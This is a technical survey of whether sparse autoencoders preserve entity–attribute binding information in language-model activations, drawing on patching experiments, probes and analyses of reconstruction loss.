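# Whether Binding Information Survives Sparse Autoencoder Reconstruction

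## Binding, sparse autoencoders and the reconstruction test

Binding in language models means matching entities with their attributes in the text that a model is processing. A model that reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London" and then answers a question about Bob must have kept London with Bob and Paris with Alice. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal state into pieces that people can interpret and produce an approximate copy of the state, which always leaves something out. The question is whether the copy loses information about which attribute belongs to which entity, and whether it loses more of that information than of the rest.

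A text in which Alice lives in Paris and Bob in London contains the same set of names and cities, {Alice, Bob, Paris, London}, as one in which Alice lives in London and Bob in Paris. Someone given only the set therefore has a 50% chance of guessing correctly where Bob lives, because the set lacks the one yes-or-no fact that distinguishes the two texts. With n people and n cities, and one person in each city, the set is consistent with n! possible pairings, which is 2 for two people, 6 for three and 120 for five.

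The same trouble arises with vectors, the lists of numbers in which neural networks store what they compute. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a network that describes a scene by adding a "duck vector" to a "capybara vector". Addition ignores order, so a duck on a capybara and a capybara on a duck produce the same sum. To tell the two scenes apart, a network needs more than the sum.

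Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, pose the problem for language models with a slightly harder example. The text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand without naming either city, and the question asks for Bob's city. The link between Thailand and Bangkok was learned in training and is stored in the model's weights, which stay fixed. The link between Bob and Thailand is new in this text, so it can only be stored in the activations, the numbers that the model computes afresh for every input. Entity tracking, which means answering questions about entities that the text describes, depends on temporary links like this one.

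### The residual stream and attention

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because layers pass information to each other only through it.

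Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions, and each works much like a lookup. A head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and sums the values using those weights, so the position whose key best matches the query gets the most weight. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing which positions a head attends to and determining what it copies from them are separable operations with their own matrices.

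If the example continues with "Bob lives in", then in the simplest arrangement some attention head at the last position has to attend to "London" and not "Paris". Both words are cities in the same grammatical slot, so the vector at "London" must contain binding information, something that matches a query about Bob and is missing from the vector at "Paris". Feng and Steinhardt identify this information with a marker that an entity shares with its attribute, while *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) ties it to the order in which the pairs appear.

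### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret because one number often responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that this happens because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. They propose that each feature is a direction in space, and that the directions can overlap because only a few features are active at once. If so, a method that finds the directions could rewrite each activation as a short sum of meaningful parts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of these directions.

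Take an activation x with d entries. The encoder computes a code

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c),

where E is a matrix, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The code has m entries, with m much larger than d, and most of them are zero. One entry of the code together with its dictionary vector is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the dictionary vectors of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation value:

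x̂ = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the dictionary, and x̂ is the reconstruction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines the reconstruction error as e = x − x̂, so x = x̂ + e holds exactly for every activation, however bad the autoencoder is.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small over a large number of activations:

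L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The squared distance rewards accurate reconstruction. The other term, the sum of the absolute values in the code, penalises codes that use many latents or large activation values. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes λ as controlling the trade-off between the two, with a larger λ giving sparser codes and worse reconstructions. As a side effect, the penalty shrinks all activation values towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a top-k rule, in which the encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the squared distance alone.

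Neither version of the loss accounts for how the language model later uses the activation. Dropping a small component that the model relies on heavily therefore increases the loss no more than dropping an equally small one that it never uses. A standard SAE also encodes each token position separately, so the link between "Bob" and "London" survives only if the reconstruction at each word preserves its part of that link. There is a separate theoretical literature on whether sparse dictionaries have more fundamental problems representing relations.

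### Ways of testing a reconstruction

Splicing means running the language model up to some layer, replacing x with x̂, and letting the remaining layers compute from the reconstruction. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the term. If the splice covers every position, later layers receive only reconstructions. A splice tests binding only if it comes before the lookup. Once a head has fetched "London" to the last position, the reconstruction there only needs to preserve the word "London", which is no harder than preserving any other word.

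Researchers usually measure the damage by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, call the increase in loss after substitution the splice cost. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a relative score called loss recovered, (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀), where H is the loss of the intact model, H* the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline because zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Loss is also a weak test of binding because most next tokens in ordinary text do not depend on who goes with what, so a model could lose much of its entity tracking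 with little change in the average. A direct test has to measure the model's accuracy on entity-tracking questions.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures an SAE's reconstruction without running the language model. It is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation (*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). Delisle and Tan explain that a high FVE can mislead because it weights each direction by its variance. If one direction has nearly all the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it well scores close to 1 even if it loses the others. Hypothetically, if binding information made up 0.5% of the variance, an SAE could erase all of it, reconstruct the rest perfectly and still have an FVE of 0.995.

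A linear probe tests for one particular piece of information. In the example, the label might be whether the city at this position belongs to the first person named in the text. The probe learns a weight for each entry of the vector and predicts the label from the weighted sum. Researchers can train probes on x, x̂ and e and compare their accuracies. They can also train one on the code z, and Karvonen and colleagues restrict such a probe to one latent or a handful, to test whether the concept has its own latent. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and Wattenberg and Viégas warn that probes easily pick up spurious correlations. Probes for binding are especially prone to this. If every training text introduces the cities in the same order as the people, a probe for "first person's city" may have learned to detect the first sentence instead.

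Activation patching tests what an activation causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, such as "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris", and saves chosen activations. They then run it on a destination prompt with the cities swapped, overwrite the corresponding activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer about Bob changes from London to Paris. Cunningham and colleagues apply the method to individual latents. For each chosen latent, they add to x the difference between its source and destination values (source minus destination), multiplied by its dictionary vector. They leave the rest of x unchanged, including the error. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patch reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the cities changes both the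 pairing and the position of each city name, so a careful experiment has to separate the two.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of SAEs and binding tend to slide between three statements:

1. Behaviour survives. A model that runs on reconstructions still tracks entities about as well as the intact model.
2. The binding is readable. Some latent, or a small group of latents, is active according to which attribute goes with which entity, across different names and cities.
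3. The binding is concentrated in the error. The reconstruction error holds a larger share of the binding information than of other information.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends a similar separation for SAE research in general, treating reconstruction, recovery of known features and preservation of behaviour as distinct endpoints. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) uses different interventions to test whether reconstructions are sufficient for a task and whether they are necessary. To test sufficiency, it substitutes x̂ for x, which is splicing. To test necessity, it replaces x̂ with its average over the data and adds the true error back, so that only e still varies with the input. If the model still answered correctly, it would be getting the binding from the error.

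Behaviour can survive reconstruction even when the dictionary has no readable binding. Gao and colleagues, and later Karvonen and colleagues, mention the limiting case of an infinitely wide autoencoder that activates one latent at a time and has a dictionary entry for every activation vector that could occur. Its reconstruction is perfect, so a spliced model tracks entities exactly as well as before. Yet the latent that is active on "London" represents only "this exact vector", and nothing in the dictionary represents the pairing. Real dictionaries can move partway in this direction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how an SAE can use fewer active latents by learning "red triangle" as one unit instead of "red" and "triangle" separately. The equivalent here would be one latent for "Paris, home of the first person", another for "London, home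 of the first person", and so on for every city in the training data. These latents would encode the binding, but someone studying them one by one would see a long list of cities.

Binding information can also be hard to read from individual latents even when the reconstruction preserves it. Suppose the model records binding along a single direction u, with +1 for the first person's city and −1 for the second's, and the dictionary has no vector pointing along u. Forty active latents, each mostly about something else, might still contribute 0.025 each in that direction, for a total of 1. If the small contributions add up to −1 in the opposite case, the reconstruction x̂ contains the full signal and the error e contains none of it, but no single latent gives more than a faint hint. A linear probe on x̂ would succeed, a probe on e would fail, and a search for a "binding latent" would find nothing.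 Failing to find such a latent is therefore poor evidence that the binding information went into the error.

Because x = x̂ + e, any part of the signal along u that is missing from the reconstruction must be in the error. An SAE that shrank everything by a tenth would leave a tenth of the binding signal in the error, along with a tenth of the signal for every other feature. To show that binding information is concentrated in the error, we therefore need to compare it with other information of similar size. Splicing results need the same kind of control, since a model that fails at entity tracking on reconstructions may be failing at everything.

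The phrase "dark matter" blurs these distinctions further, because it has two uses. Engels and colleagues apply it to the reconstruction error, the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Wattenberg and Viégas apply it to features that standard methods have trouble finding, including relations between features. Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is close to this second use, applying the phrase to features too rare for a dictionary to resolve. "Binding is dark matter" is thus a claim about the error in the first use and only a claim about readability in the second. From here on, "dark matter" has the wider meaning of information that is present in the activations but that dictionary methods fail to expose as features, whether it is in the reconstruction or outside it. The leftover vector e is still called the reconstruction error.

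## How language models store bindings in context

Judging what a reconstruction loses requires knowing how an intact model stores binding information. Most of the evidence comes from activation patching and similar interventions. In short texts, a few directions in the residual stream carry most of the binding signal. For longer lists, models also use other signals. Models also store some binding information that they do not use to answer direct questions.

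### Binding ID vectors

Feng and Steinhardt call the tag that an entity shares with its attribute a binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose tag matches Bob's. They tested the idea mostly on LLaMA-30b, with prompts about two people.

In their first experiments, they saved the whole activations at the first country's token in one prompt, at every layer, and pasted them over those at the first country's token in another. When asked about the first person, the model then named the capital of the pasted country, and its answer about the second person stayed the same. The activations at that token therefore hold both the country and whatever links it to the first person, and the link works whoever the first person is. The researchers also gradually moved the positions that the model's attention layers assign to the two names past each other. The answers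 hardly changed, so the tag is not simply a word's place in the text. Moving the countries' positions had a small effect, which they attribute to a general preference for attributes that appear later.

They then tested whether the tag is a vector that the model adds to the content:

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k).

Here Γ(a, k) is the activation at attribute a in pair k (counting from 0), f(a) represents the attribute itself, and b(k) is the binding vector. Entities follow the same formula with their own vectors. A small trained transformer whose mechanism is fully known also uses an additive scheme. The binding vector cannot be observed alone, but the difference b(1) − b(0) is easy to estimate. Subtracting the average activation at first attributes from the average at second attributes, over 500 samples, cancels out the content.

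Adding this difference at the first attribute and subtracting it at the second should make the model swap the two people's cities. The accuracies below count the original text's answer as correct, so 0 means a complete swap.

| Intervention | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap binding vectors at the attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap binding vectors at the entities | 0.00 | 0.01 |
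| Swap at both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, at both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping the tags on both the people and the countries restores the original answers, because each person's tag again matches the tag on the right country. Retrieval depends on whether the tags match, so a distortion that moved both in the same way might do no harm. The random vectors are as long as the binding vectors but change almost nothing, so an SAE's error could be as large as the binding signal and still leave entity tracking intact if it pointed in a different direction.

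Binding tags appear to fill a continuous region rather than form a fixed set of codes, and the model can tell distant points in that region apart better than near ones. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-13b by first erasing the difference between the two tags, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave each pair a new tag built from an arbitrary combination of two binding difference vectors. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the two new tags were close together, but the model answered accurately when they were far apart, even for combinations that no natural prompt had produced.

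The vectors also transfer between tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, vectors estimated on the capital-city prompts themselves gave 0.88. Vectors from prompts that list all the names before all the countries gave 0.87, those from prompts about favourite foods gave 0.80, and those from prompts about coloured shapes gave 0.71. Vectors from short biographies with sentence-long attributes gave 0.47. Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and larger models used them more reliably.

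One multiple-choice task was an exception. In tulu-13b, an instruction-tuned model, the activations at the end of an option such as "Negative" contained that option's letter. Copying the activations at the word's last token and the whitespace after it was almost enough to flip the model's choice. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding because the model stores the letter and option together instead of giving them a shared tag.

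Binding directions estimated from average differences will capture only part of the binding if a model represents it nonlinearly, spreads it over several subspaces or transforms it from layer to layer. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) lists this limitation for a similar method, which it applies to prompts where boxes undergo a swap.

### The ordering index

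*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* reports that the tag records order of mention. Its prompts place seven objects in seven lettered boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M, and end with a sentence such as "Box Z contains the". The researchers collected activations at the box letter in the last sentence across 1,000 prompts and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. At layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the boxes lined up along the first component in the order in which the text had introduced them, whatever their letters.

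To test whether the model uses this direction, they moved the first box's activation along it in equal steps. One step made the model answer "stone", the second object, and two steps made it answer "map", the third. Averaged over several datasets, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps matching its place in the list. The match was not exact in the coffee prompt, where three steps still gave "map" and four gave "string", skipping "coat". The proposed explanation is that each index occupies a range along the direction, so a step can stay within one range or jump over the next. Llama3-8B and models from the Qwen1.5 and Pythia families show similar patterns.

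When each box holds one object, order and pairing coincide. To separate them, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), by the same researchers, uses texts with three entities and four relations. For example, a boot, a radio and a chair each have a country of manufacture, design, export and prohibition, which gives twelve attributes. A language model rewrote the templated descriptions as short stories, 1,000 for each of five subject areas.

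The researchers took each attribute's activation at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and fitted a regression to find the few directions that best predict two indices, the entity's place in the order and the relation's. Two to five directions in the 4,096-dimensional space were enough. When the attributes are plotted along the top two directions, they form a grid with entities on one axis and relations on the other, and each cell holds the attributes for one entity–relation pair. The regression worked almost as well when the researchers relabelled the indices 1, 2, 3, 4 as 1, 5, 30, 100, so the activations seem to encode order rather than exact numbers.

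They then moved attribute activations towards 10,000 points sampled from this plane. The model scored each attribute highest inside that attribute's own cell, and the score fell smoothly with distance from the centre. Perturbations within the plane cut accuracy sharply, while similar ones along random directions had little or no effect. A small reconstruction error within the plane should therefore lower the model's confidence before it makes the answer wrong.

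A relation's grid coordinates depend on its meaning as well as its index, so relations with similar meanings, such as two ways of having a job, get similar coordinates. The grid's location also depends on the subject matter, and directions fitted on one subject predict the indices less well on another. Dai and colleagues reversed much of this drop by adding a shift to the activations, which they take as evidence that the grids share a structure. But their formula computes a separate shift for each cell, which lines up the cell averages almost by construction, so this result alone is weak evidence for a common layout. Stronger evidence is that the regression still explained about 95% of the variation in the indices on 13 text patterns in which entities had different numbers and kinds of relations. On a real-world dataset for extracting relations from documents, the signal appeared only where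 the texts resembled the training stories.

### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

An ordering index works well for two or three pairs but badly in the middle of a long list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It distinguishes three signals that can lead a model to the answer. The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list. The lexical mechanism uses the identity of the queried word, so a question about Ann leads to whatever the text has attached to "Ann". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that starts from the answer word and leads back to it.

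The pointer matters because attention only looks backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can contain nothing about tea, because the word has not yet appeared. If the question is who loves tea, matching on the word "tea" therefore cannot pick out the token "Tim". Instead, "tea" can receive a pointer to "Tim" as the model reads the sentence. When "tea" comes up again in the question, attention fetches the pointer, and the model follows it back to "Tim".

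To separate the signals, the researchers patched the last token's activation from one prompt into another. In the destination prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer, and none predicts "tea", the model's answer without the patch.

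| Mechanism | What the patch carries over | Predicted answer | Where it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second group" | jam | First and last groups |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale | Middle groups, when the question asks for the last item in a group |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie | Middle groups, when it asks for the first item in a group |

When groups have three items and the question asks for the middle one, lexical and reflexive signals both contribute.

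"Pie" was also the source prompt's answer, so the patch might have carried the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the source so that its answer, "cod", did not appear in the destination text. When they patched at the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod", as one would expect if the patch carried a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

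The positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, in the middle of a 20-group list. Many of the remaining errors fell on neighbouring groups, which suggests that the position signal is blurred rather than missing. The researchers fitted a formula that combines a bell curve around the indicated position with sharp peaks for the lexical and reflexive targets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's averaged 0.95, compared with 0.44 for an exact position alone. This comparison slightly overstates the full formula's advantage, because a blurred position alone reached between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for.

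The mixture varies with the text and with training. When the researchers padded the list with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same type of intervention to text prompts with up to eight objects. Models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while those also trained on images matched word content, much as the lexical mechanism does.

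Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, measured how many dimensions two of these signals, order and word identity, take up inside attention heads. They used 3,000 prompts with nine items in nine boxes and selected heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that often attended to the right box. For each head, they averaged the product of query and key over cases where the box's place in the list matched the queried item's, then subtracted the average over cases where it did not. The difference isolates the part of the match that depends on order, and its rank is the number of dimensions order takes up. Order usually took two or three dimensions, and word identity nine or ten. When they swapped the coordinates of the right box and a random other box in both subspaces, most of the attention moved to the other box, while swaps in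 random subspaces of the same size had negligible effect. The two signals left part of the attention score unexplained.

Binding information is also spread across several tokens and layers. In gemma-2-2b-it, the tokens in the list carry usable positional and lexical signals at layers 12 to 19 and reflexive ones at layers 6 to 12. The last token receives the information used for retrieval at layers 16 to 18. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to the queried word at layers 11 to 16, accuracy fell from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token after the queried word lowered accuracy to 8%, which suggests that the model copies part of the signal to that token. Feng and Steinhardt had already noticed that the token after a name holds binding information too.

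Binding information is spread more widely in models that read images. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, trained probes on image tokens that cover objects to read off each object's place in a row. The probes also worked on background tokens. In text, models may compute some bindings late. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that the models it studied tend to compute a box's contents when a question calls for them, instead of updating every box as the story goes on.

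### Current-entity and prior-entity slots

The experiments so far mostly concern information about one pair at a time. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined whether a single token can carry information about several entities. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences per character. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as patient or ambitious. They recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, at the full stops in layer 45 of 64. From the activations at each full stop, a probe had to predict the trait of every character introduced so far.

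An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights per trait, so it assumes that "Alice is patient" looks the same on Alice's tokens as on Bob's. The multi-slot probe drops that assumption. It contains several linear classifiers, called slots, and for each character a router that decides how much weight each slot's prediction gets at the current token:

p = softmax(Σₖ αₖ Wₖᵀh).

Here h is the activation, Wₖ holds the weights of slot k, and αₖ is the router's weight for that slot. The slots had no assigned roles, so any specialization came from training. With one slot, the probe's accuracy over all characters and positions was 29.7%, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four. It rose similarly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

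One slot specialised in the character being described, and another in the previous character. The probe was nearly perfect for the current character, still strong for the previous one, and much worse for earlier ones, except the first in the text. The weights of the two slots have a correlation of only 0.11, so "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" lie in almost unrelated directions.

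Bogdan and Lindsey then checked whether the model uses the prior-entity copy. They switched to short lists ("Alice is tall. Bob is cool.") and ran 200 trials per question. They asked the model who came after Alice, and its answer changed when they patched the tokens of the characters that followed her, which hold the prior-entity information. They also asked whether adjacent characters had conflicting traits, and the model shifted towards "yes" when they steered the prior-entity directions at Bob's tokens to contradict Bob's trait.

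Direct questions gave a different result. When the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, or to name the tall character, patching Alice's own tokens changed the answer, and patching Bob's had almost no effect. A probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but the model does not use that information to answer these questions. This null result is fairly strong because the patch replaced the whole activation at Bob's tokens, so it does not depend on having found the right direction. However, it comes from one model and simple lists.

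Storing two bindings on one token also seems to be hard. Given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", Qwen3-32B was barely above chance at saying who prepared or consumed which item, and much larger open models often failed too. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the combined sentences, so newer models may bind in ways not found in these experiments on open models.

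### What a dictionary would have to preserve

A few dictionary vectors could in principle cover the binding signal, since two to ten dimensions account for most of the effect measured in the interventions. This does not establish how much of the activations' variance the signal explains. The ordering index is the leading component among box letters in near-identical prompts, where little else varies. It may explain a smaller share of the variance in the ordinary text an SAE trains on, where activations also reflect everything else the model represents.

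Because part of the signal is continuous, a dictionary could represent it with one latent whose activation grows with the index, or with several latents that each cover a range. The single latent would be sensitive to shrinkage. If the indices were one unit apart and an SAE shrank every value by a tenth, for example, the seventh box's index would fall from 7.0 to 6.3, which is closer to the sixth box's 6.0. If the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations in both the list and the question, both copies of the index would shrink together and might still match. Replacing the activations in only one of them would create a mismatch.

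Binding information is spread over several tokens, so an SAE has to preserve compatible parts of it at the entity, the attribute, the tokens after them and the question. In gemma-2-2b-it, the SAE's reconstruction would have to be spliced in no later than about layer 18 to come before the lookup. In behavioural tests, a prompt with two or three pairs mostly tests positional information, while a question about the middle of a 20-item list tests lexical and reflexive information.

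Models don't use all the available binding information for every question. An SAE could drop the prior-entity copy of Alice's trait without affecting the model's answer to "Is anyone tall?" but still impair its answer to "Who came after Alice?". A latent for that copy would also be easy to misread. Bogdan and Lindsey point out that automatic labelling of SAE latents usually looks at the text immediately around each activation, so a latent that is active on Bob's tokens because Alice is tall could get a label about Bob.

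## Why a sparse dictionary might lose bindings

The theoretical case against sparse dictionaries has two parts. The first, raised by Wattenberg and Viégas, is about what happens to dictionary methods when a network encodes relations between features. The second is about how the training loss treats small components.

### How a vector can hold a relation

The simplest scheme adds a tag to the content, as with Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors. This works only because the cities are at different tokens. A single vector that summed both tagged cities would lose the pairing even without an autoencoder, as the sum of the duck and the capybara does.

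Matrix binding avoids this by transforming the content. To store the ordered pair (x, y), a network applies two fixed matrices and computes

r = Ax + By.

Swapping x and y now gives a different vector. If A and B are random rotations, the directions Av and Bv for a feature v are almost perpendicular, so the network can check whether v was in the first position by taking the dot product of r with Av. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention layers do something similar, since they add a linearly transformed copy of one token's vector to another's. Because the directions are only almost perpendicular, each extra position in the list adds interference.

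A third scheme multiplies the two vectors together. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe it in terms of fillers (the items) and roles (their places). The sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes

f(2) ⊗ r(1st) + f(1) ⊗ r(2nd) + f(7) ⊗ r(3rd),

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a matrix. To recover the second item, the network multiplies this matrix by a vector whose dot product is 1 with r(2nd) and 0 with the other roles, which leaves f(1). The drawback is size. The product of two 4,096-entry vectors has nearly 17 million entries, so a network can only hold a compressed version.

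Zhang and McCoy tested how well such products approximate real networks. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, then fitted a linearly transformed tensor product to the networks' internal states. The approximation explained about 94% of the variance. When it replaced the true state, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time, so the missing 6% contained almost nothing the task needed. For three language models given simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", the fit explained more than 60% of the variance at the full stop, which is weaker evidence because it leaves much of the state unexplained.

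The second and third schemes are nearly equivalent for a dictionary. Once the role is fixed, compressing f ⊗ r is a linear operation on f, so it equals A_r f for some matrix A_r that depends on the role. The important difference is between adding a separate tag, which requires one extra direction per role, and transforming the content, which gives each combination of content and role its own direction.

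### Echo vectors and dark matter

Suppose a layer stores z = x + Ay, where x describes the current token, y describes the previous one, and both are sparse sums of the same M feature vectors. If A is random, each feature vector v looks unrelated to Av, so z looks like a sparse sum of 2M separate features. Wattenberg and Viégas expect a capable dictionary method to find all 2M and list each concept twice. They call the duplicates echo vectors. Bogdan and Lindsey found slots for the current and previous characters that fit this description, although they used probes rather than an SAE.

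Echo vectors preserve the binding, because a latent for Av records that the previous token had feature v. Someone still has to work out that Av and v belong to the same concept. Echo vectors can also make steering harder. In one of Wattenberg and Viégas's hypothetical examples, a probe for toxic content, trained on a single token, finds only the copy inherited from the previous token. Subtracting that copy may do little if the model relies mostly on the other copy. A real example is the copy of Alice's trait on Bob's tokens, which Qwen3-32B ignores when it answers direct questions.

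Dark matter would be an actual failure of the dictionary, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe two ways it could arise. First, if a network binds by multiplication, M features produce up to M² combinations, many of them too rare for an SAE to learn. An SAE might learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but see too few examples of the two together to learn the combination. Some newer dictionaries add products of latents to the decoder to deal with this. Second, a network could in principle use effectively random binding IDs in each text, since a matching scheme only requires that different entities have IDs far enough apart. No direction would then recur often enough for a dictionary to learn it.

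Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, and experiments on language models provide evidence against random tags. Binding vectors estimated on one task still work on others, and tags correspond to order of mention, so at least some directions recur across texts. The lexical signal in long lists is at greater risk of being lost. If "ale" carries the information that it belongs to Ann, the dictionary needs separate directions for "bound to Ann", "bound to Pete" and every other name. It might learn such latents for common names but not for rare ones.

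### What the loss does to small components

Take one latent with a dictionary vector of length 1, perpendicular to everything else in the activation. Let c > 0 be the true size of the component along that vector and f ≥ 0 the latent's activation value. The part of the loss that depends on f is

(c − f)² + λf.

Its derivative is −2(c − f) + λ, which is zero at f = c − λ/2. If c is smaller than λ/2, that value is negative, which ReLU rules out, so the best choice is f = 0. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from every latent that stays active. With λ = 1, a component of size 10 becomes 9.5 and loses 5%, one of size 1 becomes 0.5 and loses half, and one of size 0.4 becomes 0.

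*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a 2024 post, contains an early version of this derivation and a test on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, reconstructions had on average less than 90% of the length of the original activations. The derivation predicts that the amount of shrinkage does not depend on how often a feature appears, but frequent features shrank more. Retraining only the dictionary vectors, a scale for each latent and the constant offset, without the penalty, closed about 24% of the gap in next-word prediction between the spliced and intact models. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addresses shrinkage in the design itself, using one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their size. Shrinkage is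 thus partly repairable, but rescaling a latent does not help if it was never active.

A sparse code also loses more of a component that is spread over many directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for an idealised dictionary that already contains every relevant direction, all perpendicular. One part of the activation lies along a single direction and follows the formula above. The other has total size b and is scattered randomly over many directions, so its share along each one is small and often falls below the λ/2 threshold. For example, if λ = 0.5 and a component of size 1 lies along a single direction, the code keeps 0.75 of it, or 56% of its squared size. If the component is spread over 10 directions, the code keeps an average of 24% of the squared size, and over 100 directions it keeps 0.24%.

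Ma and colleagues had in mind the many ways of phrasing a piece of reasoning, and they call their model intentionally simplified. Binding signals take up few dimensions, so the theorem predicts that they will be partly lost, whereas it predicts near-total loss for very high-dimensional variation.

A top-k autoencoder avoids the shrinkage but can still drop a small component. With perpendicular dictionary vectors, a latent with coefficient c reduces the squared error by c², so the encoder drops a binding tag of size 1 whenever k other latents have coefficients above 1. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) note in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that such an SAE cannot activate a new latent without switching another off. Whether a tag survives therefore depends on what else the token represents. The encoder could keep the tag in a bare list of names and cities but drop it in a story, where the "London"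 token also represents tone, topic and grammar.

### A worked example

Let the activation at "Paris" be 10p + t₀ and the activation at "London" be 10l + t₁, where p and l represent the cities, t₀ and t₁ are binding tags, and all four are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each activation has a squared length of 101. An SAE that reconstructs the city perfectly but drops the tag makes a squared error of 1, about 1% of that squared length.

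Now suppose the question is where Bob lives, and an attention head scores each position by five times the amount of t₁ there. In the intact model, "Paris" scores 0 and "London" scores 5, so the softmax puts 99.3% of the attention on "London". Losing the tags is only a 1% error, but without them both positions score 0 and each gets 50%.

Shrinkage alone does less damage. If the SAE halves the tags at the cities, "London" scores 2.5 and gets 92% of the attention. If the SAE also halves the copy of the tag that the head uses as its query, the score falls to 1.25 and the attention to 78%. "London" still gets most of the attention, but its lead is small enough that other signals could now reverse it.

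The ten-to-one ratio is invented for the example, and the ratio in a real model will vary with the layer and the text. Real SAEs can be accurate overall but much less accurate on the small components. Delisle and Tan report an SAE that explains 99.96% of the variance but misses 33% of the variance outside the largest direction.

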